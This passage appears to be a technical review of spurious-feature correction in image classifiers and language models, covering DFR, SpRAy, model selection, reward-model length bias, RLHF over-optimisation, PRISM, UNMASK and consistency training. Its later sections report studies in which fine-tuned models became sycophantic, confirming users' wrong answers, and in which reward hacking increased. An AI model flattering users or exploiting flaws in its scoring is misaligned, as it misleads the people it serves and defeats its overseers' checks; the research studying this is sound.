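DFR was at a disadvantage because it had to refit the last layer on training images, usually 8 per group, instead of the held-out data its inventors recommend. In most cases the network already classified all 32 images correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer hardly changed. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, DFR gained 10 points. Group DRO also started from networks that had already fitted most of the training data, although developers normally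 use it from the beginning of training. None of the networks were pretrained, and DFR probably needs pretraining to work well.

Bender is also the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and both authors contributed to a 2025 paper on the method. The study is therefore not an independent test of CFKD, although it openly reports the method's failure. The comparison favoured the ClArC methods in one respect, because the researchers searched extensively for the best settings for those methods but mostly used default settings for CFKD.

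The researchers trained only one initial network for each dataset version, and their main results have no error bars. CFKD's lead of 1.2 points on Follicles, with a test set of about 150 images, could easily be due to chance. Its leads of 11 to 15 points over the next-best method on the symmetric Smiling and Squares data are harder to attribute to chance, but they may partly reflect the advantage of the teacher.

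### Finding the groups from heatmaps

All the methods in the comparison except CFKD need group labels. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the parts that influenced the network's decision. This kind of analysis does not depend on the network making mistakes, so it could reveal a spurious feature even when every available dataset contains that feature.

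SpRAy first uses layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heatmap for each image. This technique divides the network's output among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. For example, if two neurons contribute 4 and 1 to an output of 5, they receive 80% and 20% of it. The heatmap shows each pixel's share, called its relevance, and these shares add up to the network's output.

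The method then measures the similarity of every pair of heatmaps h_i and h_j, for example by

$$s_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Treating the similarities as links in a network of images, SpRAy uses the eigenvectors of the matrix I − D⁻¹S to give each image a few coordinates. S contains the similarities, and the diagonal matrix D contains their row sums. Images with many strong links between them get similar coordinates and form clusters. In one cluster, the heatmaps might highlight the mouth, and in another the watermark. A person has to look at the clusters and decide which ones reflect a spurious feature.

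This worked well only for Squares. The table shows how many images in SpRAy's least accurate group really belonged there.

| Dataset | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 81.8% | 98.4% |
| CelebA Smiling | 20.0% | No usable labels |
| CelebA Blond | No usable labels | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Usable labels for one class only | 64.5% |

The figure was 63.4% on Follicles, which has only one version. In the symmetric Smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there.

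Some of these failures could still have helped a developer understand what the network relied on, even though they did not produce the group labels that the correction methods needed. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that covered part of the picture. The few images with the bar all belonged to the same class, so a network could use it as a clue. In CelebA Blond, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour instead of gender. The researchers suspect that background colour was correlated with the label in their small sample.

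Using SpRAy also took a lot of judgement. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps. They had to try many settings, especially for the layer at which relevance was calculated. For Squares, an intermediate layer separated the groups better than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. The researchers knew which feature they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have obtained the same results.

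### Choosing a model with two images per group

Choosing a model remains a problem even when the group labels are correct. Each method has settings to tune, and for all but CFKD, the researchers chose the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation data. In the symmetric datasets, this average depends heavily on four images. A mistake on one of them lowers it by 12.5 percentage points, compared with about 0.26 points for one of the other 196.

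Suppose a model is right for only 30% of minority examples. The probability that it gets all four validation images right is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If a developer tries 100 settings that all produce such poor models, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is

$$1-(1-0.3^4)^{100}\approx 0.56$$

A good model with 90% accuracy on minority examples has a 34% chance of getting at least one of the four wrong. Real models trained with similar settings make similar mistakes, so the 56% is only illustrative. Still, choosing the best of many settings on validation data is itself a form of ERM, here with a sample of two images for each minority group.

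The experiments contain several examples of this problem:

- On asymmetric CelebA Blond, P-ClArC's validation score was highest with the correction after the first layer, but its test score was highest with the correction after the sixth.
- On Follicles, the researchers selected a P-ClArC model with a test score of 76.6%. Calculating v by a different method, with the other settings unchanged, would have given 81.1%.
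- On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 79.6% with the correct group labels and 86.8% with SpRAy's, although the two sets of labels were almost identical.
- On symmetric CelebA Smiling with SpRAy's labels, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%. The model ranked twelfth would have come close to the 68.7% that RR-ClArC reached with correct labels.

RR-ClArC was affected most because it has many settings, including a penalty strength that the researchers varied from 0.1 to 10 million. Its accuracy on Follicles with SpRAy's labels was 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Group DRO has fewer settings and gave steadier results, probably because a smaller search is less likely to select a model that scored well by chance.

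### Cheaper selection

Model selection also matters with larger validation sets. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with more than 5,000 networks trained on five image datasets. It reports that a poor choice of settings can reduce worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, even when every candidate setting comes from a sensible range.

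Joshi and colleagues also propose a way to tune methods that infer the groups from a first network's behaviour, such as Just Train Twice. Normally, a developer infers the groups with each candidate setting, trains a second network on each result and compares the second networks' worst-group accuracy. They instead evaluate the inferred groups directly, which they say reduces the computation needed to choose a setting by a factor of about 100.

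Inferring groups in this way is an alternative to SpRAy, which Delzer and Bender consider the only broadly suitable option besides labelling by hand. But this method assumes that the first network learns the spurious feature early. Joshi and colleagues tested that assumption by adding objects, as a spurious feature, to photographs of places. In one version, each kind of place usually came with one type of object, such as golf balls. In the other, the object varied between three types, such as golf balls, tennis balls and basketballs, so the network learned the spurious feature more slowly.

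| Method | Worst-group accuracy, fast-learned feature | Worst-group accuracy, slow-learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice (infers groups) | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE (infers groups) | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL (infers groups) | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Balancing with known groups | 64.4% | 69.9% |

The inferred groups were good enough when the network learned the spurious feature quickly. When it learned the feature slowly, these methods mistook more minority examples for majority ones, so even the best of them scored 4 points below balancing with known groups.

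Less demanding selection also doesn't help a developer whose validation data share the flaw. Joshi and colleagues tuned every method on validation data with group labels, and for these photographs the 16 validation groups were equal in size, with about 100 images each. Even with 100 images, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of almost 5 points, and with two images the standard error is 34 points.

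## Do language models and reward models fail in the same way?

Fine-tuned language models can learn spurious features, just as image classifiers do. Reward models, which score other models' answers, can learn them too. When developers use a reward model to train another model, the training also changes the distribution of answers that the reward model has to score, which creates an additional problem.

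### Samples, labels, sources and targets

A language model that classifies texts fits the framework directly. For a model that writes answers, the label is the answer it should imitate. Developers train a reward model on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses the better one.

| Model | Training example | Label | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A text | Its class | The texts that developers collected | The texts that users will submit |
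| Model that writes answers | A prompt | The answer to imitate | The prompts and answers in the fine-tuning data | Users' prompts, with the answers they need |
| Reward model | A prompt and two answers | The answer the annotator chose | Existing answers, with annotators' choices | Answers the trained model will write, with the choices that reflect what people want |

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, give an example of the second kind. They fine-tuned language models on about 20 exercises in finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In each, the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. Two rules, checking the calculation and agreeing with the user, fit these examples perfectly. When users later proposed wrong answers, the fine-tuned models tended to confirm those too, which is called sycophancy. The study excluded training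 runs that did not produce sycophancy. Agreement with the user was a spurious feature, and the sample lacked the group that would have exposed it, users with wrong answers.

### How length gets into a reward model

A reward model r gives each answer a number. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for the prompt x is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

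A reward model is trained by empirical risk minimization with the cross-entropy loss, using the annotators' choices as labels. The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards, so anything that depends on the prompt alone cancels out. A spurious feature can therefore affect training only if it differs between the two answers, as length, tone and agreement with the user often do.

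Length can become linked to the label in two ways. First, accurate answers may happen to be longer in the sample. The counterexamples are then comparisons between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one. Second, annotators may prefer long answers for their length. If they choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the best-fitting model gives the longer answer a reward about 0.41 higher, which is ln(0.6/0.4). More comparisons from the same annotators would not remove this difference.

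In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) tested a standard reward model built on Llama-3.1 8B on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers. The model's rewards correlated strongly with answer length, and noticeably with tone and sycophancy. These correlations do not prove that the model was wrong, since better answers may be longer on average.

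The link can also change direction with the task. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched RewardBench2, another set of human preferences, for surface patterns. In the Ties subset, length had an odds ratio of 2.0 with the preference label. If half of the answers are long and half are preferred, this means annotators preferred 59% of the long answers and 41% of the short ones. In the Focus subset, however, length and heavy formatting were mostly associated with rejection. These are associations in the data, and the study did not test whether any reward model uses them.

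### How optimisation shifts the distribution

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model π to write answers with high rewards while staying close to the original model π₀:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away. The solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

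so every answer becomes more or less likely according to its reward. If length raises the reward, long answers become more common even when their content is no better. The target distribution of the reward model therefore depends on the reward model's own mistakes.

Suppose answers from the original model vary in quality q and length ℓ, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learned reward is q + ℓ. The true value of an answer is q − 0.25ℓ², so very long and very short answers are both worse. Training shifts the means of q and ℓ by 1/β each and leaves their spread unchanged.

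| 1/β | Shift in length (standard deviations) | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true value | Correlation of reward and true value among the new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | −1.25 | −0.39 |

The reward model looks useful on the original answers, and some optimisation against it helps because it does reward quality. Beyond 1/β = 2, the learned reward keeps rising while the true value falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. A test on held-out comparisons of the original answers would not reveal this, because the harm comes from answer lengths that rarely occur there. To detect the problem, developers would need new human judgements of the trained model's answers.

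Developers can also optimise without further training by generating k answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with score s has some unwanted trait. Africa and Mani prove that if η never falls as s rises, the selected answer has the trait at least as often as a random answer does, and increasing k never lowers that frequency. This is because the highest of k independent scores is at most t with probability P(S ≤ t)ᵏ, which shrinks as k grows, so selection favours higher scores, and answers with higher scores are at least as likely to have the trait.

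Even a moderate correlation between score and length makes the selected answers longer. If the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 8 answers is on average 0.71 standard deviations longer than a random answer, and the highest-scoring of 100 is 1.25 standard deviations longer.

A developer can check the condition by sorting answers by score and calculating how common the trait is in each tenth. In most of Africa and Mani's tests, the trait's frequency varied by less than 10 percentage points across the tenths, and a larger k did not steadily strengthen the effect. Selection by score was therefore not the main cause of most changes they observed. Sycophancy may be an exception, since it increased when they used a separate reward model to choose the answers for further training, although they had deliberately made these models sycophantic beforehand.

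### PRISM

Ye and colleagues propose a training method called PRISM that targets several spurious features of a reward model at once. The developer first has to name the suspected features. Software then measures an answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and the language model GPT-4o rates other features, such as sycophancy, from 0 to 10. The training loss is

$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(\Delta r_i-\lambda_1K_i\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\operatorname{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2$$

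Δr is the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and Φ_j is the score for suspected feature j. K measures how similar the two answers are in these features. It is 1 if they match in all of them and close to 0 if they differ widely.

The first term requires a larger margin when the answers are similar, which makes sense because a model cannot rank such a pair by length or tone and has to use something else. The term subtracts most where the answers do not differ in the spurious features, although Ye and colleagues describe it as subtracting the effect of those features. Its influence is small. At λ₁ = 0.1, the highest setting they used, a pair that the model cannot yet rank gets about 5% more weight if the answers match than if they differ widely.

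The second term penalises any correlation between rewards and suspected features within a batch of training examples. Removing this correlation is right only if a feature has no relation to quality in the target. If good answers are somewhat longer, a reward model whose rewards had no correlation with length would underrate them. The features that GPT-4o rates also include helpfulness, which is close to what the reward model should measure, so penalising that correlation could remove a core feature.

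The training set combined eight public collections and contained about 796,000 comparisons. On RewardBench, PRISM ranked 87.8% of pairs correctly, averaged over four categories. A standard Bradley–Terry model with the same base model scored 84.7%, and the best competing method, GRM, scored 87.0%. On RM-Bench, PRISM scored 71.0% and the next-best model 70.1%. The 71.0% appears to be an error, because the paper's figures for PRISM on RM-Bench average 73.1% across subjects and 71.3% across difficulty levels. Correlations with length, tone and sycophancy fell to nearly zero. Ye and colleagues report that language models optimised against PRISM won more comparisons with GPT-4 without writing unusually long answers.

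PRISM beats its best competitors by about one point, without error bars, and the competitors on RM-Bench were trained on different data. On the pairs that RM-Bench classes as hard, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, and five of the twelve other models did better. Removing the correlation with three known features evidently did not make PRISM reliable on hard pairs.

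The paper includes a theorem that bounds the risk of the learned reward model, but the bound covers only the gap between risk on a distribution and risk on a sample from it. It has no term for a shift in distribution, either between annotators and users or from optimisation. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the main practical limit, that developers have to know the shortcuts in advance.

### UNMASK

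UNMASK addresses that limit for text classifiers by having a language model propose the shortcuts. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that detects the pattern in any text.
2. The code runs on 5,000 examples. Patterns survive if they are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.
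3. For each surviving pattern, the method checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different.
4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the meaning.
5. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, UNMASK concludes that the classifier uses the pattern.

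The edits separate a correlation in the dataset from a feature that a model has learned. On MultiNLI, the dataset of premises and hypotheses, the first step produced 625 candidates and the second left 10. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a model with more extensive pretraining. Four of the ten show the range of outcomes:

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in the label's probability after removal | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
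|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Premise has "there", "is", "are" or "was"; hypothesis has "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| Premise has "always", "all" or "every"; hypothesis has "never", "none" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

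(The changes appear to be BERT's, since RoBERTa's was below 3 points for the third pattern.)

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model does not necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. The principle is sound, but the row is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern changed the probability about as much as removing a negation did, so the pattern seems to have failed only the significance test. The pattern occurs in just 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to detect an effect.

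A test on film reviews is more convincing. Words such as "stupid" and "superb" had odds ratios of about 5 with the label, but replacing them while preserving the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions. None of the 13 patterns tested passed. BERT had apparently learned the sentiment these words express rather than depending on the particular words.

The edits show that a classifier uses a pattern, but not that the pattern is spurious. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. An insult is a reason to call a comment toxic, so this may be a core feature. Ravuru and Srivastava also note that an edit cannot hold everything else constant, and that removing several patterns together overstates the effect of each one. People checked 100 of the edits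 and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

The same lines of code can sort examples into the groups that methods such as deep feature reweighting (DFR) need. On CivilComments, DFR with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for DFR with human group labels. The patterns covered six of the eight identities that annotators had marked in the comments, including "Muslim" and "black", but not "male" or "female". Results depended on the correction method. When the main model was trained alongside a second model limited to the spurious patterns, groups from simple word counts gave 69.3% and UNMASK's groups gave 66.0%.

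UNMASK can find only patterns that a line of code can detect. It would miss a spurious link to a topic or writing style unless particular words or measurable properties of the text indicated that topic or style.

### Training a model on its own answers

Developers increasingly fine-tune language models on the models' own answers. Consistency training, a family of such methods, encourages a model to answer similarly across repeated attempts or different versions of a prompt. It needs few or no human labels, so it could in principle either weaken a spurious feature or entrench it.

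Africa and Mani tested this with restaurant reviews. They kept only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not, which left 4,038 examples. Language models learned from half of these to rate a review's sentiment from 0 to 4. In these examples, the sentiment of the text and the mention of ambiance each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then tested the models on 4,279 reviews in which the link was reversed and recorded how often they still based their ratings on whether a review mentioned the ambiance.

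They then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Five of them created new labels from the model's own answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts or asking the model to revise a draft. The other two trained the model to react the same way to a prompt with and without a misleading cue. BCT does this by matching the outputs, and ACT by matching the internal activations.

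Reliance on ambiance fell in 50% of the 173 runs, as expected by chance. The average change for each of the five labelling methods was less than 4 percentage points. ACT raised reliance by an average of 9.5 points and BCT lowered it by 13.2, but with only 20 runs each, neither change was statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that consistency training reliably weakens or strengthens a spurious feature, though it may still have an effect in individual runs.

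A null result is plausible for a mathematical reason. Suppose a model p_θ samples an answer y to a prompt x, and the developer trains on that answer without any selection. The average gradient at the first step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

The model's own answers contain no new information about whether the rule based on sentiment or the one based on ambiance is right. Selecting or revising answers makes the gradient nonzero, but this helps only if the selection favours answers based on the core feature. When a review's ambiance and sentiment agree, both rules give the same answer, so agreement between attempts cannot distinguish them.

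The entrenchment in the paper's title refers mainly to sycophancy. Among the models that had learned to confirm users' answers, sycophancy fell in only 25% of 174 runs. Fine-tuning on a single unselected answer per prompt lowered it by 0.7 points on average, while asking the model to revise its drafts raised it by 7.8. This suggests that the selection or revision caused the increase, although most direct comparisons between methods were not significant. ACT and BCT also raised sycophancy here, though earlier work had found that they reduce it in ordinary models. This is probably because both methods train the model to copy its own behaviour on prompts without the cue, which helps only if that behaviour is sound.

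### Do larger or better-pretrained models rely less on spurious features?

A model that already understands language well should need fewer examples to learn the core feature, but it may also learn a spurious one faster. Results from published comparisons are mixed.

The closest comparison of different pretraining is between BERT and RoBERTa. After ordinary fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT scored 52.4% on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on shared words, and RoBERTa scored 74.5%. RoBERTa also ignored three patterns that BERT used. On CivilComments, BERT did better, with a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% compared with 55.7% for RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that stronger pretraining helps against word overlap but does not stop models from linking demographic identity with toxicity. Both models are small by current standards and were fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples,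 so this comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning on a few.

Reward models of different sizes show no steady trend either. On RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, standard Bradley–Terry models scored 40.8% with 2 billion parameters, 65.1% with 8 billion and 57.2% with 34 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on another dataset scored 80.3%. These models come from different families, and the category does not isolate spurious features.

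Africa and Mani's experiments include 70-billion-parameter models and small fine-tuning sets. Consistency training reduced reliance on ambiance more often in the 70-billion-parameter models than in smaller ones. But it increased reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in all ten runs, whereas in smaller models it had more often reduced reward hacking. There were only ten runs for each behaviour, and the larger models used different training settings.

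Earlier training may matter as much as size. When Africa and Mani applied the labelling methods to two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had made sycophantic, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base model but hardly changed in the version already trained to follow instructions. Both versions have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference.
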